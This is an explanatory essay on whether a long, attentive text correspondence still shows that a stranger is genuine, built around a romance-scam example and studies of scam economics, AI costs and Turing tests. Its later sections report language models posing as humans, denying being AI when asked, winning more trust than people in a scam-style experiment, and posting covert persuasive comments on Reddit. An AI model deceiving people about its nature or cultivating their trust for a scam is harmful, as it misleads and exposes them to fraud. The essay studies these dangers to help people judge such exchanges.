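After the chats in the first experiment, each person guessed how much their partner enjoyed nine common activities, such as cooking and sports. People told to ask many questions guessed only slightly better than people told to ask few, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Among people given no instructions, those who asked more did learn more. Huang and colleagues suggest that having to come up with extra questions may have kept the instructed questioners from remembering the answers. Their partners still liked them more for asking, even though they asked because a researcher had told them to. A worker in a scam compound also asks questions under instruction, and Carol has no better way of telling than those partners had.

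In speech, fitting replies and quick replies tend to occur together. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, West, Huston and colleagues (2025) analysed ten-minute conversations between 300 participants and a trained research assistant whom the participants believed was an ordinary stranger. They counted follow-up questions and what they call verbal validation, such as paraphrasing the other person or offering support. Participants who did more of this had quicker exchanges, and their conversations scored higher on other measures of connection. The links were less consistent in a second study of brief small talk, and neither study shows that the listening caused the connection.

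West and colleagues also explain why words can be better evidence of listening than nods. Someone who is only pretending to listen can nod or say "mhmm", but has to understand a remark to paraphrase it. For the same reason, Vivian's question about the stairs is good evidence of presence, though not of humanity, since Jason could have asked it too. The question could be evidence of her identity if it drew on something only an old friend would know, but it draws on what Carol told her that week. It isn't evidence that Vivian is right about cryptocurrency, or that she is honest, since someone planning to cheat Carol has at least as much reason to remember the stairs as a friend does.

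### What a week adds

Walther's social information processing theory predicts that people who want to get to know each other will adapt to text, using wording and timing to do what tone and expression would otherwise do. Each message may carry less social information than a minute of talk, so closeness takes longer to develop, but with enough messages people can become as close as they would in person. Some early accounts of online communication instead expected text to keep people at a distance, because it leaves out faces and voices. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, distinguishes theories in which people adapt to the missing cues from ones in which they exploit the absence of cues, and so match or even surpass the affinity they would feel face to face.

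In 1996, Walther introduced the idea that online communication can surpass face-to-face communication, and called it "hyperpersonal". *Language, Psychology, and New New Media* (Walther and Whitty, 2020) revisited the model after twenty-five years. It has four parts. The first is selective self-presentation. Vivian can mention her successful uncle and leave out where she is typing from. Second, the medium makes this easier, since she can rewrite a message until it sounds right and doesn't have to control her facial expression. Third, Carol fills in what she can't see, and tends to do so generously. She has never heard Vivian sound bored, so she imagines a woman who always finds her interesting. Fourth, the two reinforce each other. Carol writes warmly to the Vivian she imagines, Vivian answers in kind, and Carol takes the answer as confirmation.

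All of this can happen without deceit. Two sincere people could become closer in a week of texting than over a week of lunches, and might be a little disappointed when they met. But a swindler can use every part of the process. The person typing can tell from Carol's replies which version of Vivian she likes best, and give her more of it.

The Dartmouth conversations also offer evidence that closeness grows with time. The students felt more connected as the ten minutes went on, and within a conversation, elapsed time predicted their ratings about nine times as strongly as reply speed did (standardised coefficients of 0.27 and 0.03). However, the students were talking face to face, the researchers did not vary how long they talked, and ten minutes is a poor guide to what happens over a week. The result therefore does not test Walther's more striking claim, that text can overtake speech.

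The evidence for that claim is mixed. In a review of the hyperpersonal model, Fulwood (2020) identifies four areas where the findings do not support it: how people use language online, how much they disclose about themselves, the spread of platforms with pictures and video, and the wider context of online communication. Pictures ought to limit idealisation, because they replace part of what the reader imagines. They would limit it less if the sender chose them for effect, or if they showed someone else, as scammers' photographs may well do.

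Of the five beliefs, a long exchange mostly affects those about identity and honesty, because Carol now feels that she knows Vivian. The length is some evidence, since an invented life gets harder to keep consistent as it grows. But Vivian can scroll back through the same written record that would help Carol catch a contradiction, and use it to avoid one. Idealising Vivian makes Carol more confident without giving her any more evidence. Neither the length of the exchange nor the idealisation is evidence that what Vivian says is correct.

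### From liking to trust

Nearly all the experiments on speed and questions measured liking, enjoyment or connection. Liking and trust can occur separately, as when people like someone they wouldn't lend money to. Fewer experiments measured trust, and their results are less clear.

In *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2020) ran fourteen experiments with 7,565 people. Participants heard, watched or read about someone answering a question either immediately or after a delay (up to ten seconds in one experiment). They judged slower answers less sincere, whether the question was about something trivial or was put to a suspect in a police interview. They seemed to assume that a slow speaker was holding back the truth or making something up. The effect was smaller when the delay had an innocent explanation, such as recalling something from long ago, and when the answer was unflattering, presumably because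 people have less reason to invent such an answer. Telling participants to ignore the delay could also reduce the effect.

The assumption that quick answers are sincere has some basis, because studies have found that liars tend to answer more slowly. But it can also make people doubt an honest person who stops to think. Earlier research on speed and apparent sincerity had mixed results, and much of it used small samples. Some studies found no relationship, and at least one found that slower answers seemed more sincere.

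During most of her exchange with Vivian, Carol can explain a delay innocently, since Vivian may be driving or asleep, so slow texts probably reduce trust in a sender less than slow speech does. Speed can still matter in writing. Lew and Walther cite an experiment in which people working together by text rated faster partners as more trustworthy.

Their own experiment is the most useful one for Carol's case because it varied both speed and fit and then measured trust. They showed 258 people a simulated chat between a customer of an online shoe shop and a representative called Ro. Some viewers read that Ro was an employee and others that Ro was a chatbot. Ro took either 8 or 40 seconds to reply, and the replies were either more or less contingent on what the customer had said. In one exchange, the customer says that he has moved to Singapore and can't find size 10E. In the less contingent version,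 Ro answers that he can't see the inventory for every region and suggests contacting a local team. In the more contingent version, Ro mentions Singapore and the 10E, but also can't find the shoes.

Viewers then rated Ro on seven-point scales. Trustworthiness covered honesty, and good will covered concern for the customer.

| Ro's replies | Trustworthiness | Good will |
|---|---|---|
| More contingent, after 8 seconds | 5.73 | 5.21 |
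| More contingent, after 40 seconds | 4.86 | 4.12 |
| Less contingent, after 8 seconds | 4.54 | 3.91 |
| Less contingent, after 40 seconds | 4.54 | 3.67 |

Only replies that were both fast and more fitting earned reliably more trust than the other combinations. Fast replies did not raise trust when they were generic, and fitting replies did not reliably raise it when they were slow. Viewers also found Ro more competent when the replies were fast and fitting. *Interactivity in online chat* (Lew, Walther and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment of the same type, in which the effect of speed also depended on whether the replies fitted. Lew and Walther suggest that a quick but generic answer may seem unconcerned.

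Viewers did not find Ro significantly more trustworthy, well-meaning or competent as a person than as a program. They did like the person more, although the messages were the same. The human scored 4.06 for social attraction, which includes whether Ro could be a friend, and the chatbot scored 3.30. So people can like one correspondent less than another and still trust both equally.

In the study, the more contingent Ro also acknowledged the customer's disappointment, so sympathy may have produced some of the effect that Lew and Walther attribute to contingency. A forty-second wait may be too slow for a shop, where people expect service, but normal between friends. The participants also watched someone else's conversation for only a few minutes and risked nothing by calling Ro trustworthy, whereas Carol has been in her own conversation for a week and would be risking $500.

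## When was a long correspondence good evidence that someone was genuine?

Twenty years ago, Carol would have had good grounds for trusting someone who wrote to her as Vivian does. A person had to compose every answer, and few swindlers could spare a week for somebody who might never pay. A long correspondence was evidence of sincerity because insincere people seldom kept one up. It is weaker evidence now because replies take very little time or effort.

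### What keeps a signal honest

Economists and biologists have both asked why anyone should believe a message when the sender might gain by lying. They answer that a signal separates honest from dishonest senders only if the dishonest would lose more by faking it than they would gain. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of used-car dealers, who can afford to offer a three-year guarantee on a sound car but not on one they know is bad. A buyer who knows nothing about engines can therefore learn something about the car from the offer.

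Przepiorka and Diekmann turn this idea into a game. One player, the truster, decides whether to trust the other, the trustee, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. Some trustees expect to go on dealing with the truster and would lose more by ending the relationship than they would gain from one betrayal. Others would rather take the money and leave. Before the truster decides, the trustee can pay a cost *c* to send a signal, which separates the two types if

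V − P > c > T − P

Here V is the value of a lasting relationship to the first type of trustee, T is the payoff from a single betrayal, and P is what a trustee gets if nobody trusts them. V equals R/(1 − δ), where R is the payoff from each honest exchange and δ is the probability of another one. If R is 10 and δ is 0.9, V is 100. If T is 30 and P is 5, any signal that costs between 25 and 95 will work, because sending it is worthwhile for an honest trustee but not for a cheat.

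A week of messages passed this test. It was hard to fake because a swindler had to write to so many people who never paid. Suppose the week takes a hundred replies of two minutes each, from a writer who costs $6 an hour, for a total of $20. Vivian is asking for $500, so she would happily do the work if she knew that Carol would pay. But she doesn't know. If one correspondent in fifty pays, each is worth $10 on average, and a swindler who spends $20 on each of them loses money.

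A signal can be reliable without being a burden to honest senders. An influential theory in biology, the handicap principle, held that the burden was necessary, and that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden even to a healthy peacock. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned high or low quality to the students who acted as senders. All senders wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, but the receivers did best by giving it only to high-quality senders. In one set of conditions, the stronger of two signals cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more, so only high-quality senders had a reason to choose it. The difference between these two extra costs affected the signals' reliability much more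 than the amount high-quality senders paid did. Signals were very honest even when high-quality senders received money for using the stronger one.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reached the same conclusion mathematically. In their model, how much honest senders give up to send a signal has no effect on whether communication stays honest. This fits letters well, since a lonely person who likes Carol may enjoy every message and give up nothing by writing to her for a week. The week of messages was still evidence that the person was genuine, as long as it would have been unpaid work for a swindler.

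### Why swindlers seldom wrote for long

Two barriers kept that work difficult. Software could send the same opening message to a million people, but it could not hold a coherent conversation with those who replied. A person could, but only with so many people at once. The cue was reliable only while both barriers held, because either capable software or a limitless supply of cheap writers would have made the replies easy to fake.

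*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains the difference by how an attacker's costs grow with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam. If the cost doubles too, the attack is not scalable. Attacks that require effort for each target are not scalable, and neither are most attacks that use knowledge of the target. One of Herley's examples is guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. Vivian's question about who would carry Biscuit up the stairs required the same sort of effort.

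The Nigerian scam, or 419 scam, combines the two. It starts with a mass email about a fortune stuck abroad, and the scammer then has to persuade anyone who answers, one message at a time, to send money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why scammers name the country that readers most associate with fraud. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51 percent gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent named a different West African country. Lack of imagination is a poor explanation, since the same scammers invent corrupt officials, wicked in-laws and secret safety deposit boxes.

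Herley's explanation is that sending the first email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with the people who answer takes a lot. A scammer loses money on anyone who writes back and forth for a while and then realises what is happening. An absurd opening puts off most of these people, leaving the few credulous enough to pay. A more believable email would bring in more answers, including some from people who would eventually pay, but the scammer would waste so much time on the others that total profit would be lower.

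The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. The average profit per person is then

d × G − (1 − d) × C

which is positive only if *d* is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost before it makes sense to write to everybody. With the invented figures for Vivian, C is $20 and G is $480, so she needs more than one payer in 25. Even a scam that is profitable on average can ruin the person running it. Herley imagines a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 on each target and succeeds with one in a thousand. This scammer has a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding the first victim.

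Herley presents an economic model and, apart from the count of emails, little evidence of how scammers choose their words. They may copy whatever seems to work for others. That would still fit the model, because openings that attracted too many time-wasters would tend to disappear.

Carol's wrong-number text looks like an exception, since almost anyone might answer it politely. A scammer who sends it must expect to write to many people who will never pay. This fits the model if victims lose a lot or writers cost little, and both seem to be true of the compounds that use forced labour. So the second barrier had probably begun to weaken before software could do the writing.

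### What a reply costs now

Herley considered what would happen if an attack cost nothing. The scammer would profit as long as anyone paid, so he would have no reason to leave anyone out. In 2012, this seemed to describe spam but not conversation.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than eighteen months later, another model scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

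At those prices, a hundred answers would have cost $30 at first and 4 cents later. Vivian's messages are a different task, and Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A kind message about a dog is easier to write than an answer about quantum physics, but a program that rereads the whole conversation before each reply uses more computing power as the conversation grows. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. If a week of replies costs 4 cents instead of $20, Vivian's operation breaks even with one payer in 12,500 instead of one in 25.

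Scammers also no longer need an absurd opening. People who would have laughed at the Nigerian email used to drop out at the first message, and many who answered a more plausible one escaped because nobody had time to write back. Both protections are weaker now that replies take little effort.

Fraud as a whole still takes work. In the 2016 paper, Herley argues that turning access into money is usually the hard part. Thieves who steal bank passwords, for example, need accomplices to move the money before the bank reverses the transfer, and they run out of accomplices long before they run out of passwords. A fraudster who writes to Carol still needs phone numbers, accounts and a convincing app. But Carol would send the money herself, in cryptocurrency that is hard to get back, which removes some of the usual difficulty. The remaining obstacles don't make the replies any better as evidence.

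Replies that take little effort to produce can also hurt swindlers. Herley suggested in 2012 that defenders could waste scammers' time with plausible targets who never pay, and calculated that making real victims ten times rarer could reduce the number a scammer finds a thousandfold. A decoy called "Jason" wasted one scammer's time for 28 days. The tactic works best on operations that pay people to write, because a fraudster who uses a program to reply to Jason loses only a few cents.

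### A week of replies in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a friendly stranger is genuine are 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8). A genuine stranger keeps up a week of tailored replies with probability 0.6, since people get busy or lose interest. A fraudster who has to pay for labour does so with probability 0.05, and an automated one with 0.9. If all fraudsters depend on labour, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.05, or 12. If all are automated, it is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The table also includes two mixtures of these kinds of fraudster.

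| Fraudsters | Chance that a fraudster keeps it up for a week | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the week | Probability that the stranger is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All depend on labour | 0.05 | 12 | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| One in ten automated | 0.135 | 4.4 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Half automated | 0.475 | 1.3 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| All automated | 0.9 | 0.67 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

In the first case, the week of replies raises the probability that the correspondent is genuine from 80 to 98 percent. In the last, it lowers the probability to 73 percent. Automating the first tenth of fraudsters already cuts the likelihood ratio by almost two thirds. When about 65 percent are automated, the week of replies doesn't change Carol's estimate.

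The fall below 80 percent depends on the assumption that genuine people stop writing more often than programs do. If both stopped equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would not change. The same assumption also implies that when all fraudsters are automated, a stranger who *stops* writing is genuine with a probability of 94 percent, because so few fraudsters stop. But Carol could not rely on this for long, because a fraudster could easily program Vivian to go quiet for a few days and come back with an apology.

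The example also keeps the starting odds fixed, which probably makes strangers look more trustworthy than they are. If replies cost almost nothing, more people can make money from fraud, and a larger share of friendly strangers will be fraudsters. Starting from even odds, a week of replies would raise the probability that a stranger is genuine to 92 percent if fraudsters relied on human labour, but lower it to 40 percent if they automated their replies.

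Carol may feel that every further day of replies adds to the evidence. It once did, because each day meant more work for a swindler, but a program can reply on the seventh day about as easily as on the first.

### Who could always afford to write

The likelihood ratio of 12 never applied to everybody. Herley's limits on attackers disappear if the gain is large enough, just as they do if the cost is zero. An attacker who believes that a particular widow has $200,000, and that there is a one in twenty chance of getting it, can expect to gain $10,000 on average, which would pay for many months of attentive letters at $6 an hour. Spies and patient confidence tricksters could make similar calculations. A long correspondence was about as weak a cue for ruling them out as it now is for ruling out a program.

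Herley points out that wealth alone doesn't make someone a good target, because the attacker also has to be able to extract the money. But an attacker who has picked out one person can study that person first, which wasn't practical for scammers writing to thousands. Carol was fairly safe because her savings were modest and nobody had singled her out. Trusting a long correspondence protected ordinary people from swindlers who needed to be quick, but it may have made people with more to lose too confident.

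Even when a long correspondence was a reliable sign of honesty, it was mainly evidence of effort. It showed that someone thought Carol was worth a week of their time, which suggested honesty only because most swindlers found that much effort unprofitable.

### Should people keep trusting by default?

Carol believed Vivian's first text before they had any correspondence to judge. She may therefore ask whether the truth-default, our tendency to believe what people tell us, is still justified now that we have lost a cue that seemed to support it.

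Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing other people. Reductionists think that Carol knows something from being told it only if she has independent grounds, from perception or inference, for accepting it. If her reason for believing Vivian was that swindlers don't write for a week, and that no longer holds, then on this view she needs another reason.

Anti-reductionists think that trust in what people say needs no such support. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that God gave people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge, a contemporary philosopher, argues that people are entitled to accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". On this view, Carol's entitlement never depended on the cue, so she can still have it without the cue. The possibility that a correspondent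 is a program run by a swindler is probably too general to count as a stronger reason against trusting Vivian, but learning that many texts that begin as hers did came from swindlers is much more specific. Reid's argument also depends on the speaker being disposed to tell the truth, and a program that somebody has instructed to win Carol's confidence may not be.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reject the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when something prompts them. They ask how anyone could recognise such a prompt without already being vigilant, a fair question for Levine's theory. They also dispute some of the evidence for automatic belief. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true.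 Participants who were distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true. But it made no difference to them whether a Monishna was a star. When later researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

Sperber and colleagues compare trust in conversation to walking through a crowd. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they keep a slight watch on where everyone is going and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. They can trust each other because they are all watching. On this account, Carol can trust people while staying slightly vigilant, and become more vigilant as the stakes rise. But a swindler who writes fitting replies gives her little to notice.

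The account also suggests that misplaced trust could do wider harm. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned the theory, Sperber (2013) argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners are watching for lies. If he is right, people who keep trusting correspondents for replies that take little effort make deception more rewarding, and so weaken the general honesty that made default trust sensible. If honesty has mostly other causes, such as conscience, this harm would be smaller. In either case, default trust is better justified with friends and neighbours, who have reputations to protect, than with Vivian, who can vanish and reappear under another name.

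Demanding better proof from everybody also has a drawback. In laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland, Przepiorka and Diekmann gave trustees the chance to pay for a signal of trustworthiness. This did not raise the overall level of trust, and in some conditions it reduced it. They think this happened because many trustees who stood to gain from cheating behaved decently anyway, so people needed a signal less than the theory assumed. Those players were not choosing among strangers who had sought them out for money, so the result is little reason to trust Vivian's uncle. But it does give Carol a reason not to demand proof from everyone who texts her about dinner, when she risks almost nothing by believing them.

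## Do people trust a machine that keeps up the correspondence?

The evidence so far suggests that programs can keep people interested and go undetected for more than a day, so replies that take little effort to produce could harm Carol. People who spent a week texting with a person and a program, believing that both were people, trusted the program more. In other experiments, people knew that one of their two correspondents was a program, and many still picked the wrong one. Even scammers have written to programs for weeks.

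### A week with two strangers

Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam workers for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and also ran an experiment. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Four took part in a pilot, 32 began the main study and 22 finished it. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least fifteen minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program running on commercial language models from early 2025, chiefly Anthropic's Claude. Both followed the same kind of seven-day plan, which drew on scammers' playbooks and relied on emotional support and steady attention. The conversations stayed platonic, and nobody could call or send voice notes.

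Afterwards the participants filled in three standard questionnaires about each partner, one on emotional trust and how reliable the partner seems, one on trust between people who deal with each other online, and one on how connected people feel in conversation. The researchers averaged the results into an overall trust score. Greenberg (2026) reports in the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the program averaged 3.78 and the person 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. A gap that large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

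The program's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those gaps. The evidence that participants felt closer to the program is therefore stronger than the evidence that they thought it more dependable. The experiments on fast and fitting replies also produced stronger results for liking than for trust.

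On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent trading app a scammer would recommend. Of the 22 participants, 46 percent installed the program's app and 18 percent installed the person's, apparently 10 and 4 people. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests. A gap this large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time if all four who installed the person's app also installed the program's, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did.

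The requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the program recommended a productivity app and, as Greenberg reports, claimed to have written it. The researchers used different apps because two strangers asking for the same thing on the same day might have made participants suspicious. But someone might try a new friend's own app as a favour and not bother with a game, so the request may account for some of the difference. Installing either app also risks much less than investing $500.

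Participants liked the program because they found it attentive. One called it a very good listener and wrote that "it made me feel heard and understood", and another found its company "almost addictive". These descriptions closely match what psychologists call perceived partner responsiveness. Participants also sent the program 70 to 80 percent of their messages, which makes the trust scores harder to interpret. Anyone who writes three times as much to one partner has more opportunity to grow close to that partner, so a person who received as many messages might have earned as much trust.

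Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. The program sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but participants readily accepted an apology for being forgetful. Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out without help that a partner was a program. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a program, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one.

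The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. That may explain why the participants reinterpreted odd moments as clear signs, but not why they were right, since guessing would have produced about eleven correct answers. The week of messages apparently contained enough evidence to identify the program, but hardly anyone used it until they had a reason to. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, because the participants had never considered that a partner might be a program. They also had a real person to compare the program with, which Carol does not.

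The experiment has other limits. Its sample of twenty-two people from around one university was small and unusual. Ten others withdrew. The researchers attributed this to a lack of time or interest, but people who lost interest may also have trusted their partners less. The fifteen-minute rule kept conversations going that might have ended within a day in real life. The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training. They lacked the experience of scam workers and the desperation of people who work under threat, so a real scammer might have matched or beaten the program.

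The models are also old now. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model in the study is no longer available, and that a newer one, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably applies to complete scams, including the investment pitch, which is much easier to recognise than the friendly conversation before it.

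They ran three commercial content filters on 250 machine-written conversations that imitated the friendly stages of a romance scam, each covering seven days. The filters flagged a few of them, always for the wrong reason. One was flagged for harassment because the supposed scammer had joked affectionately about the other person's awkwardness. A conversation like Carol's with Vivian contains little that a filter would flag until someone asks for money.

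### Can people tell when they know to look?

In a Turing test, the machine doesn't have the advantage of surprise, because the interrogator knows that one correspondent is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as human, and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell.

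Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They had published the main result a year earlier in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators had five minutes to talk to a human and a program at once on a split screen. Some programs played a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang, while others had only the aim of seeming human and some background information. The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules, for comparison. They later repeated the test with 205 people and a limit of fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the human. Guessing would produce 50 percent.

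| Program | Persona | Time limit | Interrogators chose the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

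Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that it fitted interrogators' idea of a human better than many humans do. Without a persona, the same model was usually identified as the machine, but that doesn't offer Carol much reassurance, because anyone who used a program to play Vivian would give it a persona.

More time did not make people reliably better at spotting a program. In the longer games, a typical conversation had 22 messages instead of 8, and interrogators still did no better than chance against the two modern models. The fall from 73 to 59 percent is weak evidence about the effect of time, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. The longer games also lasted only fifteen minutes, so the results may not hold for a week of correspondence.

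Most interrogators tried what Carol probably would, making small talk in 61 percent of the shorter games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Asking about human experiences was among the least useful approaches, perhaps because models learn from text full of people describing what it is like to be in love. The few interrogators who wrote something bizarre were right more often, but they may have been better judges anyway. Familiarity with chatbots made no consistent difference. The undergraduates were somewhat more accurate than the online workers, possibly because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots. Local knowledge had also helped students in one of the lie-detection experiments.

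In 19 percent of the games, interrogators asked whether the witness was human. This is a poor test because a program can deny that it is a program. The program in the week-long experiment did, and Greenberg reports that the same researchers recently got similar denials from newer models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI while playing a human. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models often didn't admit it when asked a simple question, but did when challenged more strongly.

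People also mistake other people for machines. In an earlier experiment, interrogators talked to one witness at a time and said whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and real people human only 67 percent of the time, so they mistook real people for machines about a third of the time.

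People misjudge who wrote a text partly because they look for the wrong signs. Before models could pass such tests, for *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked people whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions, including dating profiles. The participants did little better than guessing. They tended to treat contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a model can easily produce all three.

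The text does contain better clues. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right 89 percent of the time. The human interrogators had been right in 55 percent of the same games, and in only 40 percent of those where the program had a persona. Longer conversations were not reliably easier for people or for software. GPTZero is newer than the models it judged here, so it may do worse on current ones. It also did poorly on ELIZA, which is plainly a machine but doesn't write like a language model.

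In some newer tests, people seem to do well at telling humans from programs. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats classified the other participants correctly 72 percent of the time, perhaps helped by the programs' messages being more than three times as long as people's. But half of those they judged to be human were programs. If these figures describe the same judgements, most of the participants were programs, and calling everybody a program would also have been right 72 percent of the time. People did notice a difference, since they recognised about two thirds of the humans and, on the same assumption, mistook only about a quarter of the programs for humans.

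Machines were easier to detect in speech. In the English-language part of *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took human speakers for human 87 percent of the time and the most convincing machine for human 38 percent of the time. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so a voice may already be weaker evidence than these results suggest. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons on tasks from conversation to describing pictures and also concluded that programs are getting closer to people.

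### Programs in real correspondence

A scammer who writes to a decoy wastes working time, whereas participants in a Turing test lose nothing if they are wrong. The decoy "Jason" belonged to an early version of Chatterbox, a system that Spokoyny and colleagues then ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. Scammers contacted its invented victims from 4,725 accounts, and the system conversed with 568 of those accounts. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages and lasted 7.8 days on average, with the longest lasting 46 days. Scammers sent about two messages for every one they received.

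The scammers were somewhat wary. In most of these conversations they asked a question to test whether the victim was genuine, sometimes as bluntly as "are you a real person?", and in a fifth of them they asked for a selfie. Some also warned their targets about other scammers, presumably to seem honest.

The averages probably make Chatterbox look more convincing than it was, because human reviewers helped it and scammers who saw through it quickly would often have left before the tenth turn. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more modest results in *The Imitation Game*, where they used a similar system against 53 people running video-chat scams on the messaging service Telegram. In just over 56 percent of the interactions, the system held a conversation of several rounds without the scammer noticing that it was a bot.

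A scammer may also carry on despite doubts, in the hope of being paid. *Send to which account?* (2025) mentions an older program called "Lenny", which stalled telephone scammers by playing them the same recordings over and over. Lenny could not adapt its replies to what callers said, but it kept them on the line. People who badly want a conversation to be real may not need the replies to fit very well.

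Programs have also written covertly to people who were not trying to cheat anyone. In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. Some were in the voice of invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. Neither the users nor the moderators had agreed to take part. A draft of the study reported that the comments were unusually persuasive and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. This is limited evidence of trust, because the exchanges were public arguments rather than friendships, and a user who suspected a program could have ignored it without commenting.

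### How scam operations use AI

Carol's correspondent is still probably a person, though perhaps not one who composes every reply. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The finding that 87 percent of staff do conversational work comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so the share may differ elsewhere. But insiders consistently described the same split between low-level workers and senior staff.

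From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it mainly to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies based on the chat so far. At least three quarters of the interviewees described faked faces or voices, which scammers use in short video calls meant to prove their identity. Fewer than 35 percent described attempts at automation, such as trials of a model helping one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a program that built a victim's trust entirely by itself. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

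Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. Compounds pay many workers little or nothing, and Greenberg adds that some also collect ransoms for them. The argument that software has made a week of replies much cheaper assumed a writer who costs $6 an hour, so for a compound that relies on forced labour, the saving may be small or nonexistent. But model prices have fallen since the interviews, and a fraudster without a compound has no forced labour to use instead. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that such an operation could now run from a two-bedroom apartment.

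Carol's belief that Vivian is human is harder to judge if a person and a program produce the replies together. A worker might paste her message about Biscuit into ChatGPT and send back the question about the stairs without thinking about the dog at all. Carol would be right that a human was there, but wrong to take the reply as evidence that this person had understood her. Some of the scammers who wrote to Chatterbox may have worked the same way, in which case one program was answering another while a person copied the messages across.

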